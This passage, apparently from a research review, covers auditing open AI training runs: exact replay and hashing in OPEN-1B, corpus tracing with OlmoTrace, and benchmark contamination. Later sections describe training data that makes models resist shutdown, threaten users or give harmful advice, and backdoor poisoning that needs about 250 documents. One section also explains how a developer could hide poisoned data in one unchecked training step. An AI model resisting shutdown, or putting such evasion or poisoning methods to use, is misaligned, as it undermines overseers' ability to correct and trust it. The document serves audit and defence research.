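Together, the memorisation tests and hashing take about 1.3% of the original training computation if the verifier samples 1% of the documents. Retraining suspicious segments adds to this. Blended checkpoints aren't always a sign of deception, since Ai2 openly averaged several sets of weights to make the 32B Olmo 3. To verify such a model, an auditor would have to test the checkpoints that went into the average and then recalculate the average.

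Undisclosed additions are the most important case for an auditor, and memorisation tests can't detect them because the verifier doesn't have the extra documents to test. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of program code to one segment of web text, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual. Retraining the segment revealed the difference, but the verifier has to choose the right segment to retrain. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, because both can involve very little data, and it can also miss small direct edits to the weights.

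These checks therefore support a claim that the developer did little of its training on undisclosed data, but not that the model never trained on a particular novel, which might make up a few hundred thousand tokens out of trillions. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, where the developer can't specify the data in advance.

### Exact replay in OPEN-1B

Most of these gaps come from tolerances, which an auditor doesn't need if every processor gets exactly the same result. Gensyn, a company that builds infrastructure for distributed AI, designed OPEN-1B to make this possible and released it in September 2026. The model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on about 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. The training data combines four public collections of web pages, code, and scientific and mathematical text. Gensyn published the data, the code, and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

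The arithmetic relies on RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations. RepOps performs every sum in a fixed order, even when another would be faster on the hardware. It always rounds after multiplying and again after adding. Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes other processors do the same. In general, it makes results match across machines by restricting them all to what the least capable one can do.

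Random numbers need similar treatment. Training software uses them to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, but different processors produce different sequences from the same seed. Ordinary generators also keep a running state, so the numbers can depend on how the machine divides the work. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The 500th number is therefore the same whether one processor generates the whole sequence or a thousand share it.

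The order of the data must not depend on the size of the cluster either. Gensyn's software uses the seed to decide which source supplies the next document, then to shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. It joins the documents into one stream, cuts the stream into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, and only then divides the windows among the processors. A cluster of 48 processors and a single laptop would therefore work through the same windows in the same order.

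At every step, the cluster also calculated hashes of its data, its weights, the proposed adjustments to the weights and the state of the optimiser, which is the part of the program that decides how large each adjustment should be. To check a step on one device, an auditor does the following:

1. Load the weights and optimiser state from just before the step.
2. Rebuild the batch of text from the published data and seed.
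3. Take the place of each of the 48 processors in turn, and calculate the adjustments that it would have proposed.
4. Add these up in the order the cluster used. The cluster first added the results from the eight processors in each machine, then combined the six machines in pairs, so the auditor's program has to keep the same groupings.
5. Update the weights, hash the new state and compare it with the published hash.

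The hashes must match exactly, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a tolerance. A match shows that the training step was carried out as reported, because finding two different states with the same hash is practically impossible with a good hash function. If even one document in the batch was different, the hashes won't match.

Donaghy and colleagues say the method works on Nvidia and Apple graphics processors as well as ordinary computer processors. It is still slow. A typical step contains 4.7 million tokens, and Gensyn's measurements of an eight-processor machine imply that one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, would take about 15 minutes to replay it. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor starting from one may have to replay, and thereby check, up to 99 other steps to reach the one of interest.

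### The price of exact arithmetic

Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on 48 H100s over 29.5 days. Without hashing, Gensyn's reproducible version processed 217,500 tokens a second, about five times slower than the 1.136 million processed on the same six machines by an optimised version in PyTorch, the standard training software. The real run used hashing, which reduced the reproducible version's speed to 169,400 tokens a second, nearly seven times slower than the PyTorch version. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by calculating the hashes on the graphics processors.

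Gensyn did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit integers because bf16, the more precise 16-bit format common in training, would have made the slowdown worse. Donaghy and colleagues then trained the same design in PyTorch with bf16, using the same recipe and data order. By the end, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) higher than the bf16 model's. OPEN-1B's final training loss was 2.60, which means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 7.4% on (geometric) average, compared with roughly 9.1% for the bf16 model. The gap is mostly due to the 8-bit arithmetic, which exact replay doesn't strictly require.

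OPEN-1B also averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for the pretrained 1B version of OLMo 2. That comparison is weaker evidence about reproducibility, because OLMo 2 trained on ten times as many tokens.

A fivefold slowdown is tolerable for a demonstration model but would be a lot to ask of Ai2, whose 32B Olmo 3 Think model cost an estimated $2.75 million to train. With the same slowdown, it would have cost nearly $14 million. Ai2 would have a more trustworthy training record, but the model might well be worse. Better software could reduce the overhead. Gensyn reports that it fell from 6.8 times on one machine to 5.2 times on six, mainly because PyTorch lost more speed as the cluster grew.

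### How many steps auditors need to check

Someone must replay the training run before its single final hash can prove that the model was "trained exactly as declared", though Donaghy and colleagues write that the hash itself proves this. Suppose a developer trains on undisclosed documents during one step and publishes the hash of the resulting weights. The later steps will all replay correctly, because each starts from the state that the developer published. An auditor will find the deception only by replaying that step.

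Gensyn's approach spreads the work among many volunteers, who each certify a few steps. If they certify 1,000 distinct steps chosen at random from 80,957, the chance of including one particular step is 1,000/80,957, or about 1.2%. The chance of including at least one falsified step rises quickly if the developer falsified more of the run.

| Distinct steps checked at random | 1 step falsified | 10 steps falsified | 100 steps falsified |
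|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 12% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 40,000 | 49% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Partial checking is therefore good at ruling out widespread cheating but can easily miss a single bad step. How much this matters depends on what someone could achieve in one step. A typical step of OPEN-1B contains 1,152 windows of text, enough to hold the small number of poisoned documents that a backdoor can require. It is less clear whether a backdoor planted in one step would survive the rest of training, but a developer could avoid that problem by planting it in the final step.

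Auditors can improve on random selection by starting with the steps that changed the weights most, as in proof-of-learning, or by always checking the last few hundred. Volunteers also need to coordinate. If they picked steps independently, many would repeat each other's work, and 80,957 checks would still miss about 37% of the run. They would also need a way to deal with people who certify steps without replaying them.

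Full coverage may be more realistic than the volunteer scheme suggests. The original run used about 32,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $64,000 at the $2 an hour implied by Ai2's estimate for Olmo 3. A university or government institute could pay that to replay the whole run, and the checkpoints would let it split the run into about 810 pieces and replay them at the same time.

It is unclear how much of the run outsiders have checked. Donaghy and colleagues describe the audit software and the plan for sharing the work, but don't say how many steps independent auditors have certified. Engineering problems forced Gensyn to restart training several times from earlier checkpoints, and it compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from before the restart. This is useful evidence that the software works, but it doesn't replace an outside audit. For now, "fully auditable"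 means that people could audit OPEN-1B, and they still have to rely largely on Gensyn's account of the model's provenance.

Gensyn has a commercial interest in the method. It developed RepOps for a planned market in computing power. Gensyn's *Verde* explains that buyers in this market need a way to check work by suppliers they don't trust. In April, Gensyn (2026) launched Delphi, a market where people trade on the outcomes of events and AI models settle the results. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* says that Delphi's trading fees support the network and its digital token, and that the network's AI decisions depend on Gensyn's reproducible software. Gensyn therefore benefits if people consider approximate checks inadequate. Its criticism of them is still fair, because Choi and colleagues had already admitted that their method could miss backdoors.

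A more practical concern is whether auditors can inspect RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues list among the things they provide to the public but also call "proprietary". If auditors can run the library but not inspect it, they depend on Gensyn's code to check Gensyn's work, and a flaw in that code could affect the original run and the replay in the same way. The best safeguard would be for someone else to write a separate library that follows the same rules and gets the same hashes. The method has had some academic recognition. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) won the best poster award at a leading security conference, but most of that team works at Gensyn, and the award doesn't show that anyone has audited the model.

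### What a perfect proof would leave open

OPEN-1B is a base model, so even a complete replay would cover only pretraining. Developers could use the same approach for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, where the examples are fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning is harder, but an auditor with the same weights and random numbers could regenerate the model's answers if the program that generates them is also exactly reproducible. The vLLM experiment achieved an exact match between the program that generates the answers and the one that trains on them, though an audit would also need the results to match across different hardware.

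People who use a model through a company's website can't hash the weights that the company is running, so the company could publish a fully verified model and serve a different one. Gensyn's *Introducing REE* describes software for checking this. It issues a receipt that links an answer to a particular model, prompt and settings, so that someone else can rerun the job and compare the answers.

Replay also can't show why the developer chose this run. A developer could train several models on the declared data with different seeds and release the one whose behaviour it liked best. Choi and colleagues let developers vary part of the seed so that they can run more than one experiment. Gensyn used 42, a number programmers often pick as a joke, so it probably didn't search for a favourable seed. Earlier experiments can also influence the final choice of data and settings, and a perfect record of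 the last run wouldn't include those experiments.

A proof of weight provenance shows that the declared data and recipe produced the weights, but not how the data affects the model's behaviour. Donaghy and colleagues claim that it lets an auditor be absolutely certain which biases may be present. That is true only in the weak sense that any bias must have come from the declared data and recipe. About 80% of OPEN-1B's mixture is web text. If a stranger had planted poisoned pages on the web and they had passed the filters, every training step would replay perfectly and the model would still contain the backdoor. The proof would guarantee that the harmful pages are among the mixture's 332 million documents, but the auditor would still have to find them.

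## Searching the corpus for the source of an output

The earliest searches of public training data examined the datasets without starting from a model's output. Outsiders found the bias in C4's filters and the links to abuse images in LAION-5B this way. Others looked for test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) cites two studies from 2023 and 2024 that found reworded test items in public corpora such as the Pile.

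Tracing starts with a passage that a model wrote and searches the model's training data for the same words. Ai2's OlmoTrace does this for Olmo models in a few seconds.

### How OlmoTrace finds a match

A response of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 spans, or unbroken runs of tokens. The training data of the 32B OLMo 2 assistant contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, so scanning all of it for every span would be impractical. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using infini-gram, a search engine that sorts the corpus in advance.

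Infini-gram's index is a suffix array, which lists every suffix in the corpus in alphabetical order. A suffix is the text from any word in a document to the document's end, so a four-word document has four suffixes. Suppose the corpus consists of two documents, "Ann lives in Leeds" and "Bob lives in York".

| Place in the list | Suffix | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann lives in Leeds | Ann's |
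| 2 | Bob lives in York | Bob's |
| 3 | in Leeds | Ann's |
| 4 | in York | Bob's |
| 5 | Leeds | Ann's |
| 6 | lives in Leeds | Ann's |
| 7 | lives in York | Bob's |
| 8 | York | Bob's |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. A computer can find them by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 rounds.

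Now suppose the model writes "Ann lives in York". For each word, OlmoTrace looks up the text from that word to the end of the response. The first lookup is for the full sentence, which isn't in the list but would fall between places 1 and 2. The suffix that shares the longest opening with it must be at one of those two places, and place 1 shares "Ann lives in". One lookup is therefore enough to find the longest match from that word. The second lookup, for "lives in York", matches place 7 exactly. The last two find "in York" and "York", which OlmoTrace discards because they lie inside a longer match. The remaining maximal spans are "Ann lives in" and "lives in York".

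A real response produces far more spans than anyone would want to read, and most are commonplace. OlmoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain unusual words. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the response, rounded up, which gives 23 spans for a 450-token response and one for the example. Both of the example's spans contain "lives in", so OlmoTrace keeps the one with the rarer of "Ann" and "York".

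For each surviving span, OlmoTrace retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans into one highlighted passage and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents higher for sharing words with the query, especially rare ones. The query is the user's prompt together with the model's response.

Merging can mislead the user. In a longer response, OlmoTrace might keep both of the example's spans and highlight "Ann lives in York" as a single passage. Neither document contains that sentence, and it could be false even if both documents are true. Users would have to open the documents to notice.

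Liu and colleagues timed the system on 98 conversations whose responses averaged 458 tokens. Finding the spans and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average, not counting the merging and ranking. They also had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the results from 0 to 3. The top-ranked document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

Auditors who don't want to depend on Ai2's servers can build their own index. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, built one for Olmo 3's pretraining data, which took 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours and 52 terabytes of storage. They also had to write their own tracing program. Liu and colleagues describe the core of OlmoTrace as open source, but according to Barmina and colleagues, Ai2 has released only a wrapper for the search service.

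The two programs found the same longest matches on the same inputs. The new one also found exact matches for all 360 test passages that Barmina and colleagues took from the corpora they had indexed. If a search for particular wording finds nothing, an auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the wording isn't in the indexed data.

### What a match shows

A match in OlmoTrace shows only that the words were available to the model during training. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as having caused the output, or as evidence that the output is true. Ai2 advertises the tool less cautiously, as a way to see why a model behaves as it does.

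Short matches often occur by chance. Barmina and colleagues took sentences that did not appear in full in the training data and searched the data for parts of them. The matching spans averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest was 49, so they count a match as long only if it has at least 50 tokens.

Some text also has only one natural form. Liu and colleagues traced a correct solution to a competition mathematics problem and found one step, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. They offer this as an example of tracing a model's mathematical abilities, but a model that had learned to do the calculation would write the same line as one that had copied it.

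Even when a long match makes copying likely, the corpus may contain many copies of the passage. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, the first 50 tokens of a long match typically occurred 18 to 71 times, depending on how Barmina and colleagues prompted the model. A text search can't determine which of these copies influenced the model. Attribution methods address that question.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used tracing to investigate whether a model copies its moral judgements from its training data. The researchers asked OLMo 2 32B to reason through moral dilemmas and traced 26,382 of its English responses. About 3.1% of the tokens overlapped with retrieved training text. Of these, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. Right and wrong answers overlapped almost equally. The researchers conclude that the model mostly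 abstracts from its training data instead of reproducing it.

That may be true, but the 1% figure is weak evidence for it. A verdict is much shorter than the reasoning that leads to it, so verdicts would account for few of the copied tokens even if the model had taken every one from a document. Farid and colleagues report no adjustment for this. They also applied OlmoTrace's filter for rare spans before counting, and very short verdicts would rarely pass it. The filter makes the 3.1% hard to interpret too, because it excludes every match that OlmoTrace scored as too ordinary to show. Some of the remaining matches were only phrases from the prompt or formatting such as "Step 1:".

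Their results on training stages also need a baseline. Post-training data supplied 2.8% of the documents retrieved for English responses, compared with 96.4% from pretraining. But by Liu and colleagues' count, post-training data makes up only about 0.05% of the documents in OLMo 2's training data, so it was retrieved roughly 50 times as often as its size would suggest. Style may explain this, since Farid and colleagues point out that data from the later stages contains structured explanations much like the ones the model writes. A match may therefore show where the model learned to present an argument rather than where it acquired its moral views.

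### What a missing match shows

A model can learn an idea from a document without repeating its words, so a failed search doesn't show that the idea was absent from the corpus. Computer code is a good test of this because a program works the same way after someone renames its variables.

In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of renaming in fragments of public code. Each word of more than three letters that occurred more than twice in a fragment had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random string. They then tested whether OlmoTrace and their own hybrid method could find the original among 100,000 pieces of code. The hybrid method uses a neural network to pick 100 similar pieces, then ranks these by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment. A method scores 100 if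 it always ranks the original first and 50 if it always ranks it second.

| Length of fragment | OlmoTrace | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

Each renamed variable breaks a verbatim match, leaving pieces so short that they occur in many other files. OlmoTrace did better on very short fragments because they seldom contain a renamed variable. Its score still rose with length, so verbatim search still worked after renaming, though less well.

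Gurioli and colleagues call their test of OlmoTrace preliminary, and it may exaggerate the gap between OlmoTrace and the hybrid method. They seem to have tested OlmoTrace only on fragments that had gone through the renaming step, whereas half of the fragments used to score the hybrid method had not. But renaming changes the code only slightly, and code that a model had also restructured would be harder to trace with either method.

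### Memorised text

Verbatim search is most reliable for claims about wording, such as the claim that a model reproduces its training text. Researchers often test this by giving the model the beginning of a known document and checking whether it continues the text correctly. Barmina and colleagues did this with the base version of Olmo 3 32B and two smaller fully open models, and also searched the whole corpus for everything the models wrote.

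The wider search found much more copying. The models reproduced the next 50 tokens of the document in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases, but 9.0% to 13.6% of their outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from somewhere in the training data. Most of the copying was therefore from other documents, and the researchers would have missed it without the corpus.

How much a model copies also depends on the prompt. When Barmina and colleagues prompted with everyday sentences that weren't in the training data, fewer than 1% of outputs contained a long match. With no prompt, 41.4% of Olmo 3's outputs did. That rate is less alarming given that 72 of the 100 matched outputs they inspected from Olmo 3 in this setting were coding exercises or other code. Post-training could change these rates in either direction, so they don't measure how often an Olmo assistant copies.

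### Test questions in the training data

Public data is especially useful for checking novelty claims, because an auditor who doubts a test score already has the test's text to search for. The usual method is to look for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that appear in both the test and the corpus. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 for GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4.

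Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program called decon to remove test material from Olmo 3's midtraining data. It checks n-grams at regular intervals through each document against a list taken from the tests. When one matches, decon counts how many of the n-grams on either side also match, and if enough do, it removes the whole document. It relies mainly on matches to the test questions and uses matching answers or passages as supporting evidence. For multiple-choice tests, it searches for the full text of an answer, since a letter such as "B" would match almost anything.

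The team set the threshold by reading examples and weighing missed copies against documents removed by mistake. They ran decon on the midtraining and long-context data but not on the much larger pretraining mix, because research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The pretraining data may therefore contain test questions, but anyone can search it for them.

Using such a search, Spiesberger and colleagues found that at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, had leaked word for word into the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Ai2 had reported the model's score on that test and has since fixed the error.

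It is harder to say how much the leak raised the score. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Instruct further on exact copies of half the puzzles, its accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on those puzzles and by 6.5 points on the other half. But the model had already trained on many of the puzzles in both halves, so these gains don't measure the effect of the original leak.

### Reworded test questions

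An n-gram search can miss a reworded test question. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, even when the wording is different. They searched for these in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then had a language model judge the closest matches.

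They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Ordinary decontamination would have caught very few of these. The method used for Olmo 3 removed 5.83% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates. Even the best single method, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed only 6.52% and 0.27%. Translating a question would hide it from n-gram search even more effectively, because hardly any sequence of words would still match.

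Even a low error rate in the judge can inflate the share of problems with at least one duplicate, because the judge examined 100 candidates per problem from each dataset. If it wrongly accepted 5% of them, nearly every problem would appear to have a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of a sample of non-duplicates they had labelled by hand, so they had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs. For MBPP, the judge accepted about 40% of the close matches, too many for most of them to be errors. The CodeForces figure is less certain. It could also be too low, because the judge missed some real duplicates.

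A more basic objection is that some of these duplicates may be legitimate training material. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the duplicate in Olmo 3's midtraining data is an ordinary function that does this. Any large collection of code will include a similar function, and a model trained on it learns part of the skill the test is meant to measure.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a test's questions to distinguish real learning from familiarity with the test. On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to about 86%, while performance on a related test stayed flat. They conclude that the model had become better at MuSR without becoming better at reasoning. However, the model scored close to chance on the related test, so an improvement might not have shown up in its scores. Training on duplicates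 of questions from MBPP, a programming test, also raised performance on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like improved programming than familiarity with one test.

They also ran a more realistic experiment, in which each duplicated MuSR question had four reworded versions among 10,000 training examples, their estimate of how often duplicates of an MBPP problem occur naturally. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on questions without duplicates than a model trained on clean data. There was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap appeared because the clean model got worse. But two Qwen models, whose clean versions improved with training, showed gaps of about 10 and 11 points after ten passes. Reworded questions can therefore inflate a score even when they are rare.

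A developer who claims that a problem was new to a model should therefore specify what would count as having seen it before. A search of the full corpus can show whether the exact wording was there. Whether a search finds an equivalent problem depends on how broadly the auditor defines equivalence and how much of the corpus they can embed. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight H100s to embed 260 gigabytes of text, which was only 1% of the pretraining data.

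### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics scores

Contamination is also central to a dispute over reinforcement learning. In the usual method for mathematics, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives 1 to the correct ones and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If the program instead assigns scores of 0 or 1 at random, they contain no information about which answers are right, so there is no obvious reason for the model to improve.

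Yet according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the Qwen model's training data included the MATH-500 test, and that training on random rewards helped the model recall the answers. They gave it the first 60% of each problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from a newer test.

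Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems to test whether random rewards help any model that is good at mathematics. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, so they think mathematical strength can be ruled out as the explanation for the gains from random rewards. This conclusion is a little too strong, because long arithmetic expressions are a different kind of task from MATH-500 problems. A better comparison is AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition, where *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared.

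The review presents two rival explanations and describes the question as open. The first is that clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the model, amplifies Qwen's existing tendency to reason in a code-like style. The second is that random rewards help models that are already strong. Proponents of the second explanation calculate that clipping has too small an effect to matter, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family.

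*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. It also argues that the problems used in its own training runs weren't contaminated, because their datasets aren't among the sources Qwen's developers list. Outsiders can't check that list against the actual corpus. Even if the list is complete and the training problems were clean, test problems could still have leaked, and Wu and colleagues found evidence that some had.

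Fully open models provide a useful comparison because researchers can search their training data for the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with incorrect rewards raised the scores of Qwen3-8B but not those of OLMo 2 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The training also didn't make OLMo 2 or Llama noticeably better at completing truncated test questions. But both were much weaker than Qwen before this training, so either Qwen's greater strength or contamination could explain the result.

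Olmo 3 is a better comparison. Ettinger and colleagues trained a set of models called RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, skipping the other post-training stages. They used 13,300 mathematics problems, after removing any that overlapped with the pretraining data or the tests. Correct rewards substantially improved results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, while random rewards produced no improvement on any test. This is some evidence against the explanation based on strength, because the model was strong enough to learn from correct rewards but still gained nothing from random ones.

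Ettinger and colleagues also treat the lack of improvement as evidence that their decontamination worked. This assumes that random rewards would have brought out any leaked answers, which is the point in dispute over Qwen. Their own work is another reason for caution, since the leaked GSM8K problems didn't raise Olmo 3's score even in ordinary testing. Searching the corpus for the test questions is a more direct check.

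Olmo 3 could also help settle the dispute. Researchers could run its midtraining twice, adding MATH-500 to the data in only one run, and then train both models with random rewards. If only the model that had seen MATH-500 improved, that would be direct evidence that contamination can produce gains like Qwen's.

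## Predicting behaviour from reading the data

Text search starts from output a model has already produced. An auditor who has all the training data could also read it and predict how a model trained on it will behave. This would be more useful than tracing an output afterwards, because the developer could fix the data before training. It would also catch problems that developers now find late. Anthropic, for example, learned only after release that a dataset about business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

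Some behaviour is easy to predict from the data. If thousands of examples contain rhyming answers, the model will probably answer in rhyme. Side effects, which are changes in behaviour outside the subject matter of the training data that caused them, are much harder to predict.

### Three kinds of side effect

Betley and colleagues described the best-known side effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws but didn't mention them. The models then gave harmful advice and expressed hostile views about humans in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

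The effect did not appear when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, so an auditor who read only the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one. A common explanation is that a model learns what sort of person would write its training examples. Someone who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways, whereas someone who supplies it for a class isn't.

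Training on narrow facts can also change a model's persona, the character in which it answers. In a later paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on outdated bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A reader of the data might notice that the names were old, but would probably expect the model to learn only the names.

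In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through text that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), gave a teacher model a preference for a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers acquired the same preference. This generally worked only if the teacher and student started with the same weights. In that case, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs also moves its weights towards the teacher's, even if the outputs are about something else.

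Reading the numbers more carefully wouldn't reveal the preference, because the effect depends on the student's weights as well as the text. This is somewhat reassuring for Olmo 3, because unrelated models wrote much of its synthetic data. A developer who trains a model on text from an earlier version of the same model has more reason to worry.

### Poisoned documents

The side effects above came from datasets devoted entirely to one kind of example, but planting a backdoor can take far less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. About 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, although the largest trained on more than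 20 times as much text as the smallest.

The backdoor in these experiments only made the model produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. It is uncertain whether so few documents could plant a more complicated behaviour, or whether the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion weights. If the number does stay constant, reading a sample of the corpus offers very little protection. If someone had slipped 250 such documents into the 3.87 billion in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, an auditor who read a million at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing even one of them.

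### Can researchers foresee side effects?

Until recently, only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects were known, too few to measure how well anyone can predict such effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, describes an automated search for more. The search looks for datasets that cause a chosen behaviour, read like ordinary post-training data and give a reader no reason to expect the behaviour.

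They chose eight behaviours:

- recommending self-harm
- encouraging drink-driving
- threatening the user
- resisting being shut down
- speaking as if from the nineteenth century
- becoming distressed when criticised
- favouring academic careers
- siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity

The search produced 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and answers. One contains answers to everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

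To count as a success, a dataset had to raise the behaviour above the level the original model might show by chance on 75 to 96 test prompts, and at least three answers had to show some sign of it. This standard is lenient, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that many of the effects are modest and that some disappear when they repeat the training. Their final selection probably includes some chance results, because a stricter model re-marked the first-round answers instead of marking new ones.

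Most of the effects seem real, since 72% of the datasets also raised the target behaviour in all five other models the team trained on them, including Llama models and larger Qwen models. An effect that carries over to an unrelated model is unlikely to be the kind of subliminal learning that needs a shared origin, so the cause is probably something in the text that a sufficiently good reader could, in principle, find.

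The researchers tested human readers on 64 of the datasets. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and excluded four who misjudged a dataset that openly displayed its behaviour. The other 21 participants read eight datasets each and, for each one, chose which of the eight behaviours it would cause. Participants saw ten examples from each dataset and could open the rest, which they did about a third of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, did the same task.

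Many datasets caused several behaviours, so the main score counts any of them as a correct answer. Random guessing therefore scores 50% instead of 12.5%.

| Reader | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour it was built to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | about 67% | 12.5% |
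| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Sixty-seven percent of the datasets made the model resist shutdown, which explains the third row. Someone who predicted resistance every time, without reading any data, would have done slightly better than the researchers. Ye and colleagues suspect that training on almost any of these datasets makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it previously answered with stock disclaimers.

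This also makes the 86% less impressive. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resists shutdown", and most of its remaining correct answers came from that answer. The 57% in the last column is better evidence that it could learn something from the data, and is still far above both chance and the researchers' 21%.

The researchers made only 168 predictions, so their result has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points either way. They probably did better than chance, but not by much. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, so a more patient reader might have done better. But they also had a list of eight possible answers and knew that one was right, whereas an auditor of a real dataset has no such list and doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

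### From 150 examples to a whole corpus

Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that mislead readers. Their study therefore shows that people can mispredict the effects of training data, but not how often they do so with ordinary datasets.

Even within the collection, many datasets were not very surprising. The final selection had no minimum score for surprise, and at least one of three automated readers identified the intended behaviour in 80% of cases. The researchers' accuracy fell from 24 points above chance on the datasets the automated readers found easiest to 5 points above chance on the hardest.

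The study also fine-tuned the models on the datasets alone, whereas a real training run would mix them with other examples. The supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without first writing out its reasoning, has 2.15 million examples, so a set of 150 would make up about one in 14,000. Other data might well cancel a weak tendency to apologise too much, but the study didn't test this.

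The poisoning result shows that dilution isn't reliable in general, but backdoors may be a special case. A backdoor's trigger is a phrase that hardly ever occurs elsewhere, so training on the rest of the corpus does little to weaken the response. But a change in how the model handles criticism would have to compete with every other example of someone responding to criticism. Ordinary data therefore probably counteracts small side-effect datasets more easily than it counteracts backdoors, although nobody has established how much is needed.

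The amount of reading is a separate problem for a large mixture. At the pace of the researchers in the study, one person could skim Olmo 3 Instruct's roughly 260,000 preference pairs in about 75 hours. Skimming the pretraining mix at the same number of documents per hour would take about 560 years of full-time work, and web documents are often longer than the examples in the study. Even then, the reader would have judged each small batch separately and could miss the dataset-wide patterns that Murray and colleagues describe.

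People can realistically read a post-training dataset in full, but not a pretraining corpus. For pretraining, they can only predict a model's behaviour from summaries of the data, such as the share of code or medical text, which are too coarse to show most side effects.

### How predictive data debugging works

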